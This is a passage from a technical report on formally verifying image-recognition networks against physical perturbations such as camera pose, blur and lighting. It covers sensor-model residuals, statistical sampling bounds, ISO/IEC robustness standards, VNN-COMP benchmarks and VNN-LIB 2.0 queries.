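The first step is to calibrate the sensor model. A camera's focal length and lens distortion can be measured by photographing a pattern of known size, but the measurements have errors, and bounds on pixel values are a poor way to represent them. If the model misplaces a black-white edge by a tenth of a pixel, a value beside the edge is off by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 steps on the 8-bit scale. It is better to treat the uncertain quantity as another parameter. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, known to within 1 pixel, the error moves a point 300 pixels from the centre by at most 0.3 pixels, and it moves all the other points consistently. Ladner and colleagues'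 certified pose estimation allows uncertainty in both the camera's parameters and the target's corners.

Errors that calibration misses have to be found with photographs that were not used to fit the model. For each photograph, a program searches Θ for the closest modelled image and records the remaining difference. If the search misses the best match, the estimate of δ will be too large, which is safe. The imitation network in *veriFIRE* passed a similar check, which compared it with the manufacturer's function instead of photographs.

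Wong and Kolter ran the test on a generator trained to model lighting from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. The average error on test images was 0.006. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 (the paper gives mean squared error as its example of a distance), the typical error per value is about 0.077, or 20/255, which is more than twice the L∞ radius of 8/255 at which certified accuracy is already low. Because 0.006 is an average, some pixels and photographs must have larger errors.

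*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* summarises a proof that good training makes the error small. The result is that, with high probability, each real altered image has a latent code of length at most α that reproduces it to within β. But α and β depend on the training loss over the whole population of image pairs, which one can only estimate from the pairs collected.

The same data can help in choosing a region of latent codes, which have no physical units. Wong and Kolter measured the lengths of the codes for CIFAR-10 photographs with computer-generated corruptions, such as fog and blur. A quarter of the codes were within a radius of 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. A specification with radius 3.9 may therefore leave out about half of the corruptions it is meant to describe. A larger radius covers more corruptions, but the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's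 best network under attack fell from 72.1% at radius 2.7 to 55.6% at radius 10.2. Radii also aren't comparable between images because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the generator rescales them for each one.

A useful test of a generator is a change that also has an exact formula. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark for "real-world distribution shifts" in which a generator has learned to shear handwritten digits. DeepG bounds shearing directly, so one could compare the learned set with the true one. Wong and Kolter made this comparison for rotated, shifted and skewed digits and found an average error of 0.11, much larger than for lighting.

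Paired real and simulated data can show how an error in the model affects the system's behaviour. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) considers a driving policy trained in simulation, whose input is a segmented view of the road. It proves that

> average change in the policy's output ≤ L · (average difference between the simulated and real views),

where L limits how fast the output changes with the input. A better segmentation network reduces the right-hand side without any retraining of the policy. But both sides are averages. An average change of 0.05 is compatible with a change of 0.5 in one frame out of ten, and that frame may be the one with the pedestrian in it.

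A proof may also use the simulator itself as the reference. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a network to bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and prove that the bound holds even in states they never sampled. Their examples are a pendulum and a small wheeled robot. They build the simulator from real data to keep it close to reality, but the proof does not bound the gap between the simulator and the real world.

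### Measured and proved bounds

Suppose someone photographs a sign at yaw angles of 0°, 1°, 2° and so on up to 10°, and the model is never off by more than 0.02. These measurements cover only eleven angles, and bounding the error between them requires a limit on how fast it can change. Every angle in the range is within half a degree of a photographed one, so if the error changes by at most 0.03 per degree, it is at most 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.035 throughout the range.

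DeepG uses the same argument to correct its fitted lines, which Cohen and colleagues call "unsound" until that correction has been made. For a rotated image, the program can calculate the limit from the interpolation formula, but nobody has a formula for the error of a real camera, so the 0.03 is an assumption, perhaps a well-supported one. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound that covers all states, holds with a stated probability, and explicitly includes a limit of this kind. More data tightens one of the bound's terms, and data is easy to generate when simulations can run in parallel.

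Fischer and colleagues give both kinds of bound, E, on the interpolation error that arises when a program rotates an image twice. One version estimates E from a data set by sampling images at random and counting how many pass a test, which is that nearly all random angles give an error below E. If all of 1,000 images pass, a new image from the same source will pass with a probability of at least 99.7%, at 95% confidence. The other version uses interval arithmetic to bound the error for each image as it arrives. It needs no assumption about where the image came from, but its bounds are looser and the calculation takes time while the system is in use.

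Only the estimate from data carries over to a physical camera. Interval arithmetic needs a formula for the thing it bounds.

### A norm ball around each modelled image

The right-hand side of the inclusion condition is a union of norm balls, one around each modelled image. A small pixel ball is therefore enough to describe reasonably well what a good model of fog or a turned camera leaves out, even though pixel balls describe these effects poorly when used directly.

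*TSS* (2020) uses norm balls to fill the gaps between sampled angles. Given N rotated copies of an image, let M be the largest L2 distance from any rotation in the range to the nearest copy. N certificates of radius M, one around each copy, then cover the whole continuous range. The radius can also include a residual for the camera. If every real photograph is within L2 distance δ of some exact rotation, it is within M + δ of a copy, so certificates of that radius cover it. Sampling more angles reduces M but not δ.

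A verifier can also search both parts together. Duong and colleagues put blur and pixel noise into a single linear layer:

> x′ = x + W · z + r,

where z holds the blur kernel's free weights, W is what each weight contributes to the image, and r is a separate change to each pixel, limited to ±ε. This follows the order in a camera, where the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise. With the order reversed, the blur would multiply the noise, and a product of two unknowns is not linear. For a CIFAR-10 image and a 5 × 5 kernel, the layer has up to 25 inputs for the blur and 3,072 for the noise.

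They ran 14,340 verification problems on five networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, allowing 30 seconds for each problem. For horizontal motion blur, adding noise of 0.04 to free kernel weights cut α,β-CROWN's proofs from 135 to 50. With noise on only half of the pixels, it proved 75. The number of timeouts hardly depended on the noise (45 with no noise, 62 with noise on half of the pixels, 44 with noise on all of them), so for most of the problems it no longer proved, it found counterexamples instead.

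By contrast, when the share of kernel weights that could vary rose from 20% to 100% in tests with arbitrary kernels, α,β-CROWN's timeouts in one of the three groups rose from 87 to 168 out of 300, and the counterexamples it found fell from 81 to 58. The larger set contains every image in the smaller one, so it can't have fewer real counterexamples. The number found fell because the verifier ran out of time.

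Noise of 0.04 is large for a residual. In a separate comparison, Duong and colleagues tried 0.01, or about two and a half 8-bit steps. Noise of that size alone gave counterexamples in 0% to 20% of problems, depending on the network. Combined with a small change to the kernel weights, it gave counterexamples in 15% to 85%. Raising the noise back to 0.04 added only 3 to 12 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the danger from blur, because some of the kernels also brighten the picture. They still show that separate certificates for blur and for noise don't guarantee robustness to the two combined.

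### The cost of several parameters

Splitting the range of a single angle into many pieces is cheap. A camera's pose has six parameters, and dividing each range into 20 intervals gives

> 20⁶ = 64,000,000

boxes for a single scene. At one second per box, that is about two years on one processor, or 18 hours on a thousand. Haze and blur strength, with 20 intervals each, multiply the number by 400, to 25.6 billion.

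Twenty intervals may not be enough. If an angle can vary by 10 degrees, each interval is half a degree wide, and with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, half a degree shifts the image by almost 9 pixels. However, a verifier can start with large boxes and divide only those where the proof fails. If the network is robust over most of the range, this takes much less computation than splitting everything equally.

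Ladner and colleagues cover a six-dimensional pose space with far fewer boxes, at most 5,979, or a little over four intervals per parameter. Preparing the boxes took 1.86 hours, and they can be reused for every image of that target. But the method only computes where the camera formula projects the corners of a known shape, so it doesn't have to bound a perception network.

Even 64 million successful proofs would cover only one photographed scene. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, might be city streets by day at up to 50 km/h in dry weather or light rain. Those streets contain a practically endless variety of signs, backgrounds and parked vans, and proofs for one sign in front of one hedge don't logically imply anything about the next sign. Refaeli and colleagues also had to run a separate query for each background in their fire detector.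 A generator could turn the scene into a set of parameters, but the inclusion condition would then have to hold for every street in the domain, and I can't see how anyone would check that exhaustively.

One must also know which range applies. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* acknowledges that its verification needs access to the system's true state, which is available in a simulator but not on a road. It describes this as a challenge for all work on perception-based controllers.

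### Sampling scenes

The usual way to make a claim about many scenes is to test a random sample. Suppose the system fails in a share p of all scenes in the domain. The probability that N independently chosen scenes show no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 0.1% of scenes. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

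If some trials fail, the same reasoning needs a sum. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, use the exact binomial test. To show that the failure rate is at most κ after k failures in n trials, one calculates the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the rate were exactly κ:

> sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) · κ^i · (1 − κ)^(n − i),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The claim stands if the result is at most 0.05. Two failures in 30 trials give 0.9967 for κ = 1%, so they provide no support at all for a rate below 1%. Without a failure, 299 trials are enough for that claim. With two failures it takes 628.

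The trials have to be independent draws from the domain. Three thousand consecutive video frames at 30 per second cover only 100 seconds of one drive, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate scenes. A sample collected in summer also provides little evidence about performance in January.

Conformal prediction is a related method that attaches a margin to each output. It takes n calibration photographs with known answers, such as the true distance to a sign, and sorts the system's errors on them from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the margin is the error in position 0.95 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 photographs, this is the 95th error. The system's error on a new photograph from the same source then falls within the margin with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the network's internal structure. Ladner and colleagues point out that such guarantees hold only for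 the data set considered.

The method could also set the residual term. The "error" would be the distance from each calibration photograph to the nearest modelled image, and the margin would be δ. The inclusion condition would then hold for a new photograph with a known probability, though not for every photograph. A probability of 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration photographs.

An evaluator can also combine sampling with proof by drawing 3,000 scenes at random and trying to prove the property for each one over the full range of physical parameters. If every proof succeeds, at most 0.1% of scenes in the domain lack the property, at 95% confidence. Each proof covers the worst case within its scene, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of scenes. At 64 million boxes per scene and one second per box, however, the proofs would take one processor about 6,000 years.

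Purely statistical tests need much less computation because they measure average rather than worst-case performance. Mu and Lim distinguish between the claim that no harmful perturbation exists and the claim that few enough exist. They measure the probability that the network is right on a random perturbation of a random input, and prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on it. Certified accuracy can be much lower than this probability. Suppose 60% of images have certificates, and for each of the others 1% of the allowed perturbations cause an error. The network is then right on 99.6% of random tests, but an attacker who can choose the perturbation succeeds on 40% of the images.

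Random testing can greatly understate the risk from adversarial stickers. If one sticker pattern in a billion fools the network, a test of 3,000 random patterns will almost certainly find none that do, and the reported failure rate will be below 0.1%. An attacker finds a pattern that works by following the network's gradient.

An attacker can also target the residual term. A δ measured on ordinary photographs describes the sensor model's errors under ordinary conditions. Someone who shines a lamp into the lens chooses conditions where the model is most wrong, and neither the proof nor the 3,000 trials covered those conditions.

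## How standards and verification benchmarks specify perturbations

The developer of a commercial product must choose the perturbation set before a verifier can run, and an assessor may then have to judge that choice. International standards require developers to describe the inputs a network should handle, but don't specify whether to use pixels or physical quantities. Most of the image benchmarks that researchers use to compare verifiers describe these inputs in pixels.

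### The ISO/IEC series

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are publishing a series on the robustness of neural networks. In their documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, while examples are not binding.

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. Its annex on data perturbation sets none either. The European standards bodies adopted the report in December 2023. It defines robustness as a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". Nobody could verify that, so the first step in the report's workflow is to state narrower goals. ISO/IEC warn that even "robust to inputs dissimilar to the training data" is too vague, because a network could fully meet that goal or completely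 miss it depending on the input.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of formal methods* (2023), covers proofs. It calls the set of possible inputs the domain and describes it by attributes of the environment. For a face detector, these might be that a face is at least 40 × 40 pixels and more than 70% visible. A stability property concerns the extent to which the output stays the same as the input varies over a domain. The table separates part 2's requirements from its recommendations and examples.

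| Status | Content |
|---|---|
| Required | Clearly defined attributes must determine the domain. |
| Required | Anyone proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs must state a stability property. |
| Required | A stability criterion must give the input values, the output values and the expected property. |
| Recommended | The robustness specification should set limits on the attributes. |
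| Recommended | Training data should represent the data expected in use. |
| Example | A network still recognises a car after a rotation of up to 5 degrees. |
| Example | Weather, pollution and lighting change what a self-driving vehicle's sensors record. |

The first requirement became stricter during drafting. In its 2022 draft, ISO/IEC noted only that a domain "needs to be" determined by clear attributes to be of practical use.

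An L∞ ball appears to meet all three requirements. Its attributes are pixel values, and ISO/IEC list the intensity of some pixels as a typical attribute. Its radius ε sets the limits, and the expected property is that the label does not change. A range of yaw angles would meet the requirements equally well.

For weather and lighting, part 2 suggests verifying "relevant proxy specifications", but the passage doesn't explain how to tell whether a proxy is relevant. A developer might therefore offer an L∞ ball as a proxy for fog. The DeepCert experiments on speed signs show the risk, since the network that withstood larger L∞ changes sometimes withstood less haze. (A later clause of part 2 deals with measuring the impact of perturbations.)

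Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Methodology for the use of statistical methods* (2025), is still a draft, so its wording may change. ISO/IEC list it at stage 40.60 (close of voting), which it reached on 28 April 2026 according to the Serbian standards catalogue.

The draft distinguishes robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. If a sign reader is meant for daytime driving in dry weather or light rain, a low sun is a difficult condition inside the domain, and snow is outside it. The draft requires developers to document the domain and state which kind of robustness they are assessing. It recommends that they formally describe each type of perturbation, including how much it varies and how strong it gets, and justify that description. An L∞ radius is easy to describe formally but hard to justify from conditions on a road.

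Under the draft, evaluators must test each perturbation separately where possible, and must also test meaningful combinations. Testing combinations matters because separate certificates for blur and noise don't guarantee robustness to both together, as Duong and colleagues showed in their experiments.

The draft counts adversarial robustness as robustness inside the domain, but it defines adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations". It suggests measuring the error rate under attacks with a fixed maximum change, which is a norm-ball test. A conspicuous sticker doesn't fit this definition, so a developer would have to list it as a separate perturbation.

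The draft also lets a network pass with known failures, whereas a single counterexample violates a formal specification. For a direct test of one perturbation, the evaluator sets a threshold in advance, and the system passes if its failure rate is below that threshold.

### Sensor readings in aviation

ISO/IEC point out that standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles already require developers to justify the design, implementation and testing of embedded software. Aviation has gone further towards formal methods for neural networks. In April 2023, the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a joint report on the subject.

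Collins Aerospace has also contributed a benchmark to the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe three networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings. The robustness properties allow between 2 and 16 of the inputs to change by 5% to 40%. Other properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, or to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

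A box is a more natural perturbation set here than for images. Each input is a measurement, so "this reading may be 5% too high" describes a fault an engineer can look for. A single pixel value has no such meaning, because how it changes depends on what happens to the whole scene.

### A count of the image benchmarks

Of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, 15 involve images in at least some cases, not counting malware classification and synthetic tests of the verifiers. The table groups these 15 by what varies and gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

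| What varies | Benchmarks | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, independently | 8 | 975 | 525 | 245 | 205 |
| Camera position or angle | 1 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Inputs to an image generator | 3 | 153 | 131 | 21 | 1 |
| A mixture | 1 | 120 | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| No published description | 2 | 45 | 11 | 34 | 0 |

Eight benchmarks use independent pixel changes, and they account for 70% of the cases. Four of them have descriptions that don't name a norm, and this count includes them as L∞ boxes. The mixed benchmark contains older networks rewritten into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Its sources include L∞ tests, the bias field test of uneven lighting, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses no images. One of the two benchmarks without a description varies only two inputs, so it can't be an L∞ ball over a whole image.

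The three generator benchmarks come closer to physical specifications, but only one, whose generator has learned to shear handwritten digits, tests whether a classifier stays correct. In the second, a generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network must estimate nearly the same distance from the picture. In the third, the inputs are an aircraft's sideways position and heading on a taxiway, plus two latent numbers for its surroundings. This benchmark checks that the steering network stays close to a simpler approximation, which doesn't by itself make the steering safe.

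α,β-CROWN settled 99% of the generator cases but only 79% of the cases with independent pixel changes. This is weak evidence that generators are easier to verify. The creators of several pixel benchmarks removed images that a simple verifier could already handle, and one set deliberately includes cases that had timed out before.

The traffic-sign benchmark shows how a physical concern can become a pixel specification. Its description mentions changes of perspective, shade, faded colours, lighting and objects that hide part of a sign, but its specifications include only L∞ balls, with radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, around three photographs per network. If the radii are steps on the 8-bit scale, the largest lets each pixel change by up to 6% of the range from black to white, or 15 steps. The cloud in the earlier example, which halved the light, darkened the white letters of a stop sign by 62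 steps.

Another benchmark draws its cases from networks trained for certification. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies of these networks were 66.04% at a radius of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. These are lower bounds, because α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.58% and 1.34% of the images, respectively. If the networks were robust on all of those images, the accuracies would rise to 72.62% and 36.83%. On TinyImageNet, the best certified accuracy was 28.35% at a radius of only 1/255.

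### From pixel intervals to linked networks

The camera-motion benchmark, MetaRoom, gives the verifier only the lowest and highest value of each pixel. Suppose a camera movement s, between 0 and 1, slides a bright stripe from one pixel to the next. The first pixel has the value 0.8 − 0.6s and the second 0.2 + 0.6s. The stored specification is:

> 0.2 ≤ pixel 1 ≤ 0.8 and 0.2 ≤ pixel 2 ≤ 0.8.

This box contains an image in which both pixels are 0.2 and the stripe is missing. The true views lie on a line across the box, but s no longer appears in the file, so the verifier can't restrict its search to that line.

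The competition writes its specifications in the VNN-LIB language. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone who wanted to include a camera model had to merge it with the perception network first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one that runs in the product.

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a query to include several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and to refer to values inside a network. A developer can therefore declare a camera model and a sign reader as separate networks and require the reader's input to match the camera model's output. The camera's pose stays in the query as a variable, so a verifier can split the range of poses and check each part separately.

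The language supports only addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". The yaw formula needs sines, cosines and a division, so it can't go directly into the query. It can go into the camera model's file, much as the sines and cosines in one power-grid benchmark are part of the network.

A query can also declare two copies of the same network. This could help with stickers, since a verifier that checks each video frame separately may find a different sticker for each. The query could declare one copy of the sign reader for each of two distances, with a shared variable for the sticker's content. The verifier could then check whether a single sticker fools the sign reader at both distances.

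Roy and colleagues also address number formats. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer rounds every result. In version 2.0, users must explicitly permit this treatment by declaring the values in a query as "real", and in doing so they accept that rounding may make the proof wrong.

According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the competition's main track now has a 2.0 version. All 15 image benchmarks in the table still have a 1.0 version as well, so none of them depends on features new to 2.0 yet.

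### One requirement in two forms

Suppose a developer has to show that a network recognises a particular stop sign. The network receives the central 224 × 224 pixels of the camera image. As an L∞ property around one photograph c, the requirement is:

> for every image x whose values each differ from those of c by at most 2/255, the output is "stop sign".

For the physical version, let m(D, ψ) be the sensor model's image of the same sign and its surroundings from distance D, with the camera turned by a yaw angle ψ. A brightness factor a multiplies every pixel. A patch covers part of the sign with arbitrary content, and e is the residual term. The requirement becomes:

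> for every combination of values within the limits below, the output on patched(a · m(D, ψ)) + e is "stop sign".

| Quantity | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance D | 10 to 30 metres |
| Yaw ψ | −3° to 3° |
| Brightness factor a | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Patch | one square anywhere on the sign, up to 10 × 10 cm (100 cm²) |
| Residual e | −0.02 to 0.02 at each pixel value |

Pixel values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign is 76 pixels wide at 10 metres and 25 at 30 metres. Over the same distances, the patch shrinks from 10 pixels to about 3. A yaw of 3 degrees moves the sign by 52 pixels, but it stays inside the crop.

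The start of the physical version might look like this in VNN-LIB 2.0, leaving out the patch:

```
(declare-network camera
  (declare-input P real [3])
  (declare-output M real [150528]))
(declare-network reader
  (declare-input X real [150528])
  (declare-output Y real [43]))
(assert (>= P[0] 10.0))
(assert (<= P[0] 30.0))
(assert (<= (- X[0] M[0]) 0.02))
(assert (<= (- M[0] X[0]) 0.02))
```

P holds the distance, yaw and brightness. M is the modelled image, X is the image the sign reader receives, and Y holds the sign reader's scores for 43 kinds of sign. The last two lines apply the residual term to the first pixel value, and the full query repeats them for the other 150,527. The query must also include the condition that some other label scores at least as high as "stop sign", because a verifier searches for a violation. If the verifier shows that no values satisfy all the lines at once,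 the requirement holds.

If the sensor model reproduces the photograph c exactly at some allowed distance and angle, a proof of the physical version also proves the L∞ version, because the residual allows each pixel value to change by 0.02, or about five 8-bit steps, and the L∞ version allows only two.

The residual alone makes the physical version hard to meet. Its radius, about 5/255, lies between the two radii at which the best CIFAR-10 networks reach 66% and 35% certified accuracy. The sign reader must be that robust around every modelled view, with any allowed patch in place.

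### What an assessor could check

Some checks, though not all, apply to both versions. An assessor can confirm that the product uses the verified file and prepares images the same way, and that the developer didn't pick only easy photographs. Roy and colleagues also recommend recording the versions of VNN-LIB and of the network format, since the meaning of a query depends on both.

| Check | L∞ version | Physical version |
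|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | ε, and whether pixel values run to 1 or 255 | limits in metres, degrees and centimetres |
| Match with the road | no direct measurement | tape measure, light meter, ruler |
| Sensor model | none needed | focal length, exposure, and the residual on new photographs |
| Combinations | all pixels change together | all quantities vary together, not one at a time |
| Omissions | hard to see | snow or a branch across the sign |

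An assessor can question a physical limit without knowing anything about neural networks, but has no comparable basis for deciding whether ε should be 2/255 or 3/255. For example, a car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h. If the proof starts at 30 metres, the system has only 10 metres, or 0.6 seconds, to react. The assessor might ask for a proof from 50 metres, where the sign is only 15 pixels wide.

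The physical version also gives the developer more ways to make a mistake, because it relies on a sensor model and the L∞ version does not. If the focal length is wrong or the residual is underestimated, the proof is still formally correct but covers the wrong images.

Counterexamples are easy to check in either version, because the assessor can run the network on the reported input. The 2026 competition requires that input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output is off by no more than 0.0001, the tool avoids the penalty for a wrong answer, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

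Proofs are harder to check. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but this doesn't establish that its 77 additional proofs are right. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with known counterexamples, and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. In the meantime, an assessor can ask for the same query to be run on a second, independently written verifier.
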